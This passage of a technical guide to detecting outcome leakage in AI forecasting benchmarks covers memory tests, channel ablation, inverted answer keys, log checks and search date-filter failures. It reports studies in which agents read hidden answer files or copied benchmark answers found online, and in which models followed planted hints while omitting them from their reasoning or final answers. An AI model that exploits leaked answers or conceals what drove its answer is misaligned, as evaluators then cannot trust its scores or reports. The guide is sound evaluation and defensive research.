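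To measure how a model would score without memory of the outcomes, the researchers used ChronoGPT, a family of small models each trained only on text from before a fixed date. (Such models can also be used to remedy leakage from training.) In one test, the researchers gave each question to a version whose training text ended before the year the growth figure came out. These versions had an AUC of 0.48, and a simple rule based on earlier growth scored 0.45.

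But a single ChronoGPT version with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64 over all 100 quarters. Its training data could have covered about 47 of them, so 0.64 is too high an estimate of what guessing would score. On the 53 quarters after its cutoff, it still scored 0.59. Other versions scored up to 0.70 on quarters after their cutoffs, though the 0.70 comes from only 21 quarters. The researchers attribute such scores to general associations with dates and eras. Periods of strong or weak growth last for years, so a model whose answers shift gradually with the date can match some of them by chance.

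The seven modern models in the study, all released in 2024, scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Against a baseline of 0.5, all seven appear to remember the outcomes. Six of them also scored significantly higher than the memory-free reader on the same questions, after a correction for seven comparisons. This is good evidence of memory, but the modern models also differ from ChronoGPT in size and training, and the comparison cannot fully separate the effects of these differences from those of memory. When the researchers compared the modern models with the ChronoGPT version trained up to the end of 2024, which could also have read nearly all the outcomes, none of the differences was significant after the correction.

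A companion test shows that a chance baseline can be badly misleading. Its 31 questions were about whether the US Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date. DatedGPT, a memory-free reader from another model family, scored 0.79. The researchers could not explain this score and drew no conclusions from the test. *HindsightBench* (2026), which also tests models for memory of past outcomes, calculates its recall measure only for models that beat chance, and excluded three small models that were guessing. A model with no memory could pass that check on questions like the Federal Reserve ones.

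Strong and weak quarters cluster in time, which limits what the growth questions can show. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole years rather than single quarters. They also ran a test that shifts the outcomes by whole years relative to the model's answers, which keeps strong and weak stretches intact. With 25 years there are only 25 possible shifts, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.04. All seven modern models reached it, but so did the ChronoGPT version with a 2015 cutoff, and a p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for seven models. Few years contained both strong and weak quarters, so the study could show that models had memorized which years were strong but not whether they had memorized individual quarters.

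The researchers then tested whether memory improves an actual forecast. Each model read the Federal Reserve's policy statements and minutes, and its readings went into a statistical model that estimated growth in the current quarter. This produced 150 monthly estimates covering 50 quarters. With the models that could have known the outcomes, the typical error ranged from 0.9% larger to 3.4% smaller than with the memory-free reader. But the test had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if it was at least 8.8% to 13.1%, depending on which model did the reading.

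Single years also had a large influence. All of these models did worse than the memory-free reader when 2021 was left out, but none did when 2020 was left out. The lack of a significant improvement therefore doesn't show that memory stayed out of the forecasts. An evaluator can get more statistical power by flipping more coins, but only four new quarters of US growth data become available each year.

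## Finding which channel is open

When neither luck nor guessing habits can explain a score, the evaluator has to find out how the outcomes reached the model. The evaluator first saves the logs, then rescores the answers by hand, then repeats the test on fresh draws. Next, the evaluator removes one kind of access at a time from the agent's full setup, and finally adds one kind at a time to a setup that has none.

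### Logs, scoring and fresh draws

The search for a leak starts with the logs, because reruns can overwrite files and web pages change. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 completed runs from 15 agent benchmarks. For each run they used the task's rules, a record of the agent's actions, the answer it submitted and the grader's output. Their records of tool calls include the command and the files or web addresses it accessed. A forecasting test should also save the exact prompts, the order of the questions, the pages the search tool returned, and a copy of every file the agent could open.

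Rescoring by hand means comparing the model's raw answers with the laboratory's original notes, without using the harness. Shao and colleagues report a benchmark that gave full marks to an empty submission. Closing leakage channels would not lower such a score, so an evaluator who skipped the hand check could spend weeks looking for a leak that didn't exist.

Fresh draws guard against luck only if the evaluator makes and stores them exactly as before. If the old results were in a file and the new ones are in a paper notebook, the score will drop to 50% whether the original excess came from luck or from a leak through the file.

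### Withdrawing access

In an invented example, a laboratory stores the results of 600 fresh coin flips, half of them heads. An agent with web search and file access predicts 62% of them correctly. It scores 61% without web search, and 50% when web search is restored and file access is removed.

Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, since √(0.5 × 0.5 / 600) = 0.0204. The first score is almost six standard errors above chance, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Removing search lowered the score by one point, which is well within that error, so there is no sign that the leak depends on search, although a true fall of up to about 6 points would also be compatible with the result. Removing the file system lowered the score by 12 points, more than four standard errors, so the excess depends on file access.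 By the earlier formula, an accuracy of 62% means that 24% of the outcomes leaked, or 144 flips.

The evaluator doesn't yet know which file is responsible. It could be the answer key, a cached copy of it, or a program that contains the random seed. Blocking the forecaster's access to half of the folders at a time narrows the search quickly.

Each run should start from a clean copy of the system. Shao and colleagues describe a speed test that used the same inputs for the warm-up and the timed phase. An agent stored its results during the warm-up, so the timed phase measured only how fast it could look them up. In a leak test, an agent could save outcomes in the first run and reuse them after the evaluator had closed the original channel.

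### Restoring access

An evaluator who closes one channel at a time can miss a leak when two channels carry the same outcomes. Suppose the laboratory has also posted its results on a public web page. The agent can still read the file when search is closed, and can still find the page when the file is removed, so the score stays at 62% both times and neither channel appears to leak. If the evaluator instead starts with everything closed and opens one channel at a time, both leaks show up, because each raises the score from 50% to 62%.

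Restoring access to one channel at a time can miss a leak that needs two channels together. For example, if the file contains only the web address of the results page, the agent needs the file to find the address and the web to open it. Opening either channel alone leaves the score at 50%, but closing either one in the full setup lowers the score.

The table gives the expected scores when 24% of the outcomes leak in total.

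| Where the leak is | Full access | No web | No files | Web only | Files only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 62% | 62% | 50% | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| Same outcomes in both | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 50% |
| Agent needs both together | 62% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Different outcomes, 12% in each | 62% | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% | 50% |

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks face the same problem. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that disrupting a component tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, while restoring it in a disrupted network tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Neither result implies the other. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which every agent in a team had an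 identical clone. Removing one agent at a time made each look unimportant, because its clone did the same work.

With five channels, the two rounds take 12 runs, including the fully open and fully closed setups. Testing every combination would take 32 runs, so it makes sense to test combinations only of the channels that the first 12 runs leave in doubt.

If the score stays above chance after the evaluator has closed every channel they can, the cause is something they have not removed, such as the wording of the questions or the model's memory. The evaluator can't simply switch off memory, but they can choose events from after the training cutoff or use statistical tests for memory around that date.

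*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* used later events in this way to isolate leakage through search. The researchers split each model's written rationale into separate claims and checked when each became public. They then reran the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate how much each one moved the forecast. On questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, claims from after the information cutoff accounted for at most 0.6% of the total influence without search and 17% to 19% with date-filtered search. The models could not have recalled those claims from training, so the claims must have come from the search results.

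### Changing the stored answers

The changed-answer test changes what the suspected source contains without changing the agent's access. In the invented example, the evaluator moves the true outcomes to a safe place and swaps heads and tails throughout the file. The agent's score against the true outcomes falls to 38%, as expected if it reads 24% of the items from the file. It gets those 144 wrong and guesses half of the other 456 correctly, which makes 228 out of 600. The score is almost six standard errors below chance, and the loss of a tool cannot explain this because the agent has lost none.

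For coin flips, inverting the key is a stronger test than shuffling it, because a shuffle would lower the score only to 50%.

Comparing the normal and inverted scores also shows whether a second channel is at work. Let *F* be the share of items on which the agent follows the file, and *W* the share for which it gets the true outcome some other way. If it guesses the rest,

normal score = 0.5 + (F + W)/2

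inverted score = 0.5 + (W − F)/2

Subtracting the second score from the first gives *F*, which here is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24, or 24%. Adding the two scores and subtracting 1 gives *W*, which here is zero. Both estimates have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so other channels could still have supplied about 5% of the outcomes.

Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, built a benchmark called AcquaBench around the same idea. They ran each of 135 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, under three conditions. In the first, the agent could search only the passages the benchmark allows. In the second, one passage contained an added sentence that gave the correct answer. The third used the same sentence in the same passage, but with a wrong answer of similar type and length.

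Each question ran through four tool interfaces, for 540 runs per model in each condition. The three models were small open ones from 2024.

| Model | Allowed passages only | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points |

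All four interfaces searched the same passages, so the 540 runs are not independent. Luo and Peng therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. Every interval for the final column starts at 13.5 points or higher.

The experiment shows that the scores depended on the added answer. Detecting exposure could not show this, because the agent can retrieve the added sentence whether its answer is correct or wrong, so a log check would flag both kinds of run. The improvement over the allowed passages would not be enough by itself either, since an extra sentence might help in some other way, such as by drawing attention to the right passage. The sentence with the wrong answer controls for that. However, it also pushed scores below those with the allowed passages only, so the gap in the final column combines the help from correct answers with the harm from wrong ones.

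Luo and Peng also show that a detector can miss a leak that still affects the score. Their detector looked for a single source that covered both the question and the model's answer, and it separated leaked successes from honest ones with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.97. They then split the answer between two sources, one saying that a film was dedicated to a coded name and the other saying whom the code stood for. On 36 such questions, the two models tested still scored 11.8 and 14.6 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. But the detector's AUC fell to 0.38 and 0.14, so it tended to rate leaked successes as less suspicious than honest ones.

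A harness could split its results the same way, with one file listing a code for each flip and another recording which code means heads. Searching the logs for "flip 37: heads" would find nothing, but swapping the two codes would still invert the agent's answers.

The changed source should keep the answers in their original format. When Luo and Peng wrote the correct answers in a different form, such as an abbreviation, the larger Qwen model scored 10.5 points lower than it did with only the allowed passages. The scoring still required the original wording, so the lower score doesn't show that the model ignored the source.

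Numerical questions allow a more specific version of the test, because the evaluator can plant a value that the model is unlikely to produce by itself. In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 1,000 school maths problems. It solved 78.2% without an answer key, 89.1% with a correct key and 61.3% with a key that was always one too high. Of the 387 wrong answers in the last condition, 272 exactly matched the planted number. A single wrong call on a coin flip could easily be chance, but a forecast that matches a made-up vote share to the decimal is hard to explain unless the model used the planted value.

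### What logs and reasoning traces show

If the logs show the agent opening the answer key, that channel is open, and the evaluator should close it whatever the score. Opening the key doesn't prove that the score came from it. Shao and colleagues found runs in which an agent read a hidden file but didn't use it in its submission.

With coin flips, the evaluator can check how much of the agent's accuracy above chance comes from lookups, because no flip is harder than another. Suppose the logs in the invented example show that the agent looked up 144 flips and got them all right, but scored 50% on the other 456. Lookups would then explain all of the excess. If it instead scored 56% on the others, about 2.6 standard errors above chance, there would probably be a second channel. This comparison is less reliable on ordinary questions, since those with answers online may also be easier.

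Logs can also reveal leaks that nobody thought to test for. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators need to analyze logs systematically because shortcuts can inflate scores. The automated log analysis in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) uncovered eight cases of agents finding benchmark answers online. It also showed that one agent's official prompt contained examples from the benchmark.

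But automated readers miss some cases. Shao and colleagues compared theirs with human labels on 53 runs. It caught 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied its answer from a source, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, this trace may mention a leaked answer that the tool logs don't show, such as one in the question's metadata. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested how often that happens by adding hints that pointed to wrong answers on 498 multiple-choice questions. Twelve open-weight models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7% of them, with rates for individual models from 39.7% to 89.9%. For hints that looked like an answer key in the metadata, the rate was 69.9%. These figures depend on how the traces are judged, and a second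 method gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

A system may have a leak even if its traces never mention one, because a model can omit its source systematically. If it omitted the source independently 30% of the time, it would almost certainly mention it at least once in 144 leaked flips. In a keyword count, one of Young's models, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its final answers. A model that omitted its source from its traces every time could read the key 144 times without mentioning it. An evaluator who saved only the final answers would miss even more, since the 12 models together mentioned hints in about 29% of final answers and about 88% of traces.

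Other experiments found that written reasoning often leaves out what determined the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) changed models' answers by inserting thoughts into their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed plausible insertions in 35.3% of cases and extreme ones in 5.1%. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine open-weight models often settled on an answer before their written reasoning reached it.

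Shen and colleagues examined explanations written by a model that could see the correct answer key but was told to write as if deriving the answer. They then gave the model the first tenth of each explanation, without the key, and asked for the answer. It was right 12.6% of the time, compared with 11.3% for explanations written without a key. The opening of an explanation therefore gave almost no sign that its writer already had the answer.

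A trace may also mention a hint that had no influence on the model's reasoning, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out. Traces are most useful for suggesting which source to change next.

### False diagnoses

On ordinary questions, removing a tool also removes legitimate help. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* measured accuracy as 100 minus the Brier score in percent. On questions from before the training cutoffs, date-filtered search raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 80.5 to 85.4, but it also raised the influence of leaked claims from 5.2% to 13.1%. When the researchers added a step that discarded claims from after the information cutoff, that influence fell to 1.8% and accuracy was still 83.9. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from permitted information, and an evaluator who only removed search might wrongly attribute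 all 4.9 points to the leak.

Coin flips avoid this problem because no permitted information helps predict them. If only ordinary questions are available, the evaluator can check whether the tool's output reveals the answer. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) did this for a query tool that helps a small model with hard problems. The paper tested the tool's output on another small model with its reasoning switched off, and accuracy rose only from 10.20% to 12.16%. The output seldom contained an answer the model could copy. In a forecasting test, a weak model could similarly try to state the outcome from each retrieved page, though it might miss indirect clues.

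Since tools also affect how a model guesses, closing a channel can lower the score even if nothing leaked through it. On a set with 60% heads, an agent that always calls heads with file access but splits its calls evenly without it would fall from 60% to 50%. A balanced set prevents this error, but refusals can cause another. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* found that ChatGPT models refused to flip a coin more often than the other models did. If an agent without its tools refuses 20% of the flips and the harness counts refusals as wrong, it will score 40% by guessing. With the same refusal rate, an agent that gets 62.5% of its answered flips right will score 50% and appear to have no leak. Evaluators should therefore count refusals separately.

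Another useful test is to leave the tool in place but make its contents harmless. The evaluator can keep the results file under the same name and fill it with new random flips. The agent can then work as usual, so a fall to 50% accuracy suggests that the cause is the changed contents rather than a missing tool. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a similar approach inside neural networks, where replacing a component's values with those from another input tends to disturb the network less than setting them to zero.

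An agent that finds the file missing may also look elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components in neural networks that take over when researchers disable the usual ones. If an agent turns to web search only after losing the file, its score may barely fall, even though it read every leaked outcome from the file in the original test. Comparing the logs of the two runs would show the switch.

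## Search results that already contain the outcome

If an agent beats chance with web search but not without it, its search results probably contained the outcomes. This can happen even if the harness restricts every search to dates before the information cutoff. The filter checks the date the search engine has recorded for a page, but the agent receives the current version, which may include changes made after that date.

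El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran date-filtered searches on Google and DuckDuckGo for several hundred resolved forecasting questions. Their paper, *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, describes four ways later information got through the filters.

### How later information passes a date filter

Publishers often update a page without changing its date. One question in the audit asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. It opened on 11 November 2021, and the researchers used that day as the cutoff. The search returned a database of missile launches that had been online since 2017 but had since been updated to include launches up to 2023.

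Some pages change without any editing. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, describes a search for information about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. The answer included the share price from a year later, which the search service had picked up from a live price display on a financial site. Wikipedia causes a similar problem because search services typically return the latest version of an article. A search about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi, with the same cutoff, showed that he had passed a rating of 2800 in December 2024.

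A page can also show recent headlines next to an old article. For the missile question, the search returned a 2016 article whose text predated the cutoff, but the page's list of related articles included a snippet about a December 2023 launch, which settles the question.

In other cases the date is wrong. A question that opened in November 2021 asked whether another state would join NATO before 2024. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A harness that double-checks search results against the date on the page would also have accepted it. Many results have no date at all. Tao and colleagues found that the search service Exa left 61% of its results undated and that its filter let these through.

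A complete record can reveal that an event didn't happen by leaving it out. For a question from October 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline mentions no war, so a forecaster can reasonably infer that none happened. This leak is hard to spot because no sentence on the page states the outcome. The date filter should have excluded the page because its web address contains the year 2025.

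### How often the outcome gets through

The audit's 393 questions came from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and resolved between 2021 and 2025. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers used them to collect about 100 pages that Google's filter dated before the day the question opened. They did the same on DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions. In total, they fetched 38,879 pages through Google and 34,454 through DuckDuckGo.

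OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then scored every page from 0 to 4 according to how much the page's information from after the cutoff would help a forecaster. The model received the question, the correct answer, the cutoff and the page's text, or the most relevant passages if the page was long. The table shows the share of questions with at least one page at or above each score.

| Score | Later information on the page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
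|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or none that bears on the question | – | – |
| 1 | On the topic, but no help with the answer | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | A vague hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | Strong evidence, or the answer to part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

If a question asks whether two countries will ratify a treaty, for example, a page reporting that one of them has done so scores 3. A complete record that doesn't mention the event also scores 3 at most. Searches returned major leakage, meaning a score of 3 or 4, for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. They returned the answer itself for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. About a third of all pages contained some information from after the cutoff.

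To check the judge, two people scored 134 pages by the same rules and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge's scores matched theirs on 76.1% of the pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same score. The quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.85. The judge gave a 4 to 18 of the 21 pages that the people scored 4, and to five pages that they scored 3.

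The question-level figures are more sensitive to the judge's errors than the page-level ones, because one wrong score among a question's 100 pages can make the question count as leaked. If the judge gave a false 4 to one page in 500, it would wrongly flag about 18% of questions. None of the 87 pages that people scored 0 to 2 received a 4, but 87 pages are too few to rule out an error rate that low, so the 41% and 55% are less certain than the size of the audit suggests.

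Searches with older cutoffs leaked more. On Google, about 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained information from after the cutoff, compared with 34.5% for 2023 and 26.6% for 2025. DuckDuckGo showed nearly the same decline. El Lahib and colleagues think this is because older pages have had more time to be updated. If they are right, a backtest that passes a leak check this year could fail it next year.

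### How much the leaks improve forecasts

The researchers then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. They varied which pages from Google it received.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Score 0, no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
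| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

The model's mean score was 0.108 with strongly leaking pages and 0.242 with leak-free pages, which is hardly better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The median with strongly leaking pages was 0.014, which corresponds to putting about 88% on the correct outcome. The mean was much higher because the model still got some questions badly wrong. The model did slightly worse when given only the pages rated 4, and El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the additional pages helped by confirming the information in the others.

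The gap of 0.134 between leak-free and strongly leaking pages was measured on 93 questions that the researchers chose because each had at least one page that revealed the answer. Only 41% of all the questions searched on Google had such a page, so the gap is not the average inflation across a benchmark. If those 41% improved by 0.134 and the rest not at all, the average improvement would be about 0.055.

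Even that is only a rough guide. Pages with a score of 3 would also help on some of the other questions, which would raise the average. But the experiment gave the model the leaking pages, whereas an agent has to find them. On the 93 questions, an average of 2.6 pages out of about 100 revealed the answer. An agent that opened ten pages at random would find one of these at most about a quarter of the time, though agents choose pages that look relevant.

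The judge's knowledge of the correct answer may also have widened the gap. If two pages with later information supported opposite answers, the judge could tell which was right and might score it higher. The leaking pages in the experiment would then be more reliable than those an agent finds by itself.

### Old pages that rank high because of later events

A search can leak information even if every page it returns is old, unchanged and correctly dated. Paleka and colleagues point out that when a user limits a Google search to results from 2022, Google still ranks them with today's algorithms and models. An old page about a person or place that has since become famous may therefore appear near the top, although few people would have seen it at the time. A forecaster could infer from the page's position that something happened later.

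Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020. The second result was an article about the Electoral College, which elects the US president. They argue that the article was relevant only because of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan", restricted to before December 2018, showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology prominently, though the institute became widely known only later, in the debate over the origins of Covid-19.

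Some of their examples show that date filters fail. The first result for "jan 6" had the wrong date and contained later information. A search for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, was restricted to January to September of that year but returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the prize. Ranking effects cannot explain this, because the Nobel committee announced the prize in October. The page had either changed after 14 January or carried the wrong date.

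Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for ranking leakage is only suggestive. Congress counts the electoral votes on 6 January after a presidential election, so an article about the Electoral College was a reasonable result for "jan 6" even before 2021. The Wuhan institute had recently opened mainland China's first laboratory for the most dangerous pathogens, which would have attracted attention even without the pandemic. The results of a search for "Yamal" in the first half of 2022 are harder to explain without leakage. Yamal is a major gas-producing region in Russia, but one of the top five results was a Barcelona fan forum discussion of Lamine Yamal, then a 14-year-old footballer.

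They also compared searches for two dates. A search for "October 7", restricted to before 2022, returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although Hamas didn't attack Israel on that date until 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same restriction returned ordinary results about the date and didn't mention the Battle of Waterloo, which took place on 18 June 1815. Ranking leakage would produce this difference, but two dates are too few to rule out coincidence. A stronger test would be to save the rankings for many queries now, repeat the queries in a year with the same date restriction, and check whether pages about newly famous people and places had moved up.

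A judge that checks each page for later information can't detect ranking leakage, because it would give a 0 to any page that contains none. In the audit by El Lahib and colleagues, Google's present-day ranking had selected the leak-free pages too, yet the model did no better with them than with no pages at all. Ranking leakage therefore seems to have contributed little on those 93 questions. But the model received more than 70 pages at once, so it may have missed a clue that an agent reading the top few results would notice.

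### Draws that leave a findable trace

According to Tao and colleagues, the search results that leak outcomes are mostly final scores, earnings releases and software changelogs. Publishers routinely issue these in a standard form, as they do with lottery numbers and the results of coin tosses at major sports events.

The leak that a lottery question tests for depends on which draw it asks about. Many lottery sites keep a table of past results at the same address for years, much like the missile database, so a question about any draw in the table tests for updated pages. A box showing the latest winning numbers would leak the answer only to a question about the most recent draw.

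To test whether a sidebar can leak an outcome, the evaluator needs a draw whose result appears in news headlines. One example is the National Basketball Association's draft lottery, which helps decide the order in which teams choose new players. Later articles about the teams and players mention the result again. The league also publishes each team's odds, which the evaluator can use as a chance baseline.

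To test whether the absence of a report reveals an outcome, an evaluator can ask whether anyone won the jackpot in a particular lottery draw. A coin toss doesn't work for this test because it always lands on one side or the other. If a complete list of jackpot wins leaves out the draw's date, that implies nobody won. The size of the next jackpot is another clue, since it usually grows when nobody wins. The evaluator has to work out the base rate for the lottery question from the number of tickets sold.

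Ranking leakage is the hardest kind to test with random events because a set of winning numbers rarely makes an old page more important. The evaluator could instead ask which of two shops with similar ticket sales sold a winning ticket. Older pages about the winning shop might rank higher after the news, and nothing written before the draw would help a forecaster choose between the shops.

### Checking the agent's own queries

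An evaluator who writes a good query for each draw learns what the search tool can return, but what an agent sees depends on its own queries. *AIA Forecaster* reports that on a set of recent prediction-market questions, 17.09% of gpt-oss-120b's news queries returned information about the outcome, which affected 57% of the questions. The model had the best Brier score on the set, 0.1076, compared with 0.1195 for the next best, Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers called its performance a mirage.

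On another question set, from ForecastBench, the same researchers estimated that only about 1.65% of search results leaked. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five suspicious results, the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. The two percentages come from different questions and may not be directly comparable, but they differ enough that evaluators should check every model on every question set instead of relying on one audit of the search tool.

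The evaluator first looks for each draw's outcome in the search results and pages that the harness saved during the test. If the outcome isn't there, the evaluator reruns the queries from the agent's log with the date filter off and looks for it in the new results.

Suppose this produces the following counts for 200 draws.

| Where the outcome appears | Draws | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| In the saved results | 30 | The search leaked the outcome |
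| Only with the date filter off | 110 | The filter probably kept the outcome out |
| In neither | 60 | The queries could not test the filter |

The search leaked 15% of all the outcomes, but 21% of the 140 that the agent's queries could find. The last group may include draws for which the agent searched only for betting odds. If the harness didn't save the search results, the evaluator can repeat the queries with the filter on, but the pages may have changed since the test.

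For lotteries, a program can search the saved text for the winning numbers. Coin tosses require reading the text, since a betting preview is likely to mention both heads and tails. For ordinary questions, the evaluator can have a language model judge the results, but must give it a clear rule. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters on past events, counts a result as leaking if it states a fact about something that happened after the cutoff, but not if it only gives a schedule or a prediction.

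Even with a rule, judges make mistakes. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), one model mistook a page about typical June weather in Dijon for a leak because it mentioned June 2025. Another flagged a report on the conflict in Ethiopia because it linked to an update dated three days after the cutoff, although the link's title revealed nothing about events. In a sample of 502 results, the judge in *AIA Forecaster* flagged 81, of which only 16 were real leaks, and it missed another 9. People should therefore check the flagged results and a sample of the others.

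The evaluator should also count leaks by question, because even a low leak rate per search result can affect many questions. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a second model flagged 341 of 2,272 date-filtered search results as leaks. A filter that read the text removed most of these before the agent saw them, leaving 21 flagged results among the 1,377 that remained, or 1.5%. But 14 of the 76 questions on which the agent searched the web, or 18%, still had at least one flagged result.

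## Keeping later information out of search

Evaluators have four ways to keep later information from an agent that searches the web. They can use the search provider's date filter, add a second filter that checks the text of each result, replace the live web with a frozen archive (a collection of pages saved before the outcome was known), or ask only about events that haven't happened yet. The date filter is the easiest to set up but gives the weakest protection. Evaluators get the strongest protection by asking about future events, although this takes the longest.

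### Date filters

Tao and colleagues tested the date filters of three commercial search services on 60 prediction-market questions. While each question was open, their software had searched the web and saved the results. After the questions settled, the researchers repeated two of the searches for each question, with the filter set to the time of the last saved search. A language model that knew the outcomes marked every result containing later information, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from each set of results.

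| Search results | Results with later information | Questions whose outcome the results all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved live (Tavily) | 3% | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, date filter | 18% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, date filter | 27% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, date filter | 17% | 43% | 0.194 |

The few leaks in the live results were mostly either mistakes by the judge or facts that were already public, such as a review score that had passed the question's threshold. A forecaster who always put 53% on the correct outcome would score about 0.22, as Gemini did with the live results. The forecaster would have to put 72% on the correct outcome to score 0.080, as Gemini did with Exa's filtered results. The improvement with Serper was not statistically significant.

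Tavily attaches no dates to its results, so nobody can check whether its date filter works. Exa's filter removed results dated after the cutoff but let through the undated 61% mentioned earlier. With Serper's filter on, 12% of results were still dated after the cutoff.

A harness can discard late and undated results itself for almost no money. But only 36.8% of the documents in the whole collection had a date, so this would also remove most of the permitted evidence, including everything from Tavily. It would also miss pages that publishers had rewritten without changing the date. El Lahib and colleagues found such pages on both Google and DuckDuckGo.

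### Filters that read the text

A second model can check what each page says instead of relying on its date. *OracleProto* combines this with a date filter in five steps:

1. The harness sets the information cutoff to the day before the question's recorded resolution date and adds it to every search. The forecasting model writes only the query and cannot change the date.
2. Tavily returns up to five results per search, and the forecasting model may search four times.
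3. A second model reads the cutoff and each result's title, web address, publication date and text. It doesn't see the question, the answer options, the correct answer or anything the forecasting model has written.
4. The second model decides whether to keep or drop each result. Its instructions are to drop any result that mentions a past event, a scheduled event or speculation tied to a time after the cutoff, and to drop when uncertain.
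5. The harness removes the dropped results completely, including their titles. It also removes any result for which the second model fails to give a valid decision.

The second model is not given the answer, because a filter that has the answer might discard valid early evidence pointing to it. *OracleProto* raises this objection to *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), which also filters live search results. On a coin toss, a filter that had the answer could create a leak. If it removed previews favouring heads whenever the toss had landed heads, the remaining previews would favour tails. An agent that relied on those previews would score below chance, while one that had learned the pattern would predict the opposite and score above chance.

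In a test of the second filter, four models answered 300 questions under three conditions. On a scale from 0 to 100, where random guessing gets about 34, the models scored 41 to 45 without search, 56 to 61 with both filters, and 72 to 73 with the date filter alone. The second filter lowered scores by 13 to 16 points, more than the 11 points between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test. It kept only 40% to 43% of the results. Only part of the drop in scores came from removing leaks, because the filter's instructions also exclude schedules and predictions that a forecaster could legitimately have read.

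In one accounting period, the extra screening added only about 15% to the cost of the forecasting models' tokens, even though the filter handled about four requests for every request to a forecasting model.

### What still gets through

For the audit, GPT 6.1 Sol checked 10,000 results that had passed both filters in the main test. It flagged 137, or 1.37%, for stating a fact about something that happened after the cutoff. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a random sample of 1,000 results that the model had cleared. The true leak rate among the cleared results could still be as high as about 0.3%, or about 30 more leaks, which would raise the overall rate to about 1.7%.

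The audit does not cover outcomes that became public on or before the cutoff. One question asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. Its recorded resolution date was 8 June, so the harness allowed pages published on 7 June, and one of these reported the result. At a low reasoning setting, GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and answered correctly in all three attempts. At its default setting, it answered without searching and was wrong all three times. Evaluators should therefore base the cutoff on when the outcome first became public, not on when the question was officially resolved.

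*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for forecasting from news and numerical data, used two models to check each piece of evidence. A search agent collected descriptions of relevant events, and the harness kept an event only if both models agreed that it was real and agreed on when it became public. In a review of 500 items by 47 specialists, leaks fell from 43 (8.6%) to 8 (1.6%). The paper calls these items tasks in one place and events in another, so it is unclear whether the rates are per forecast or per piece of evidence.

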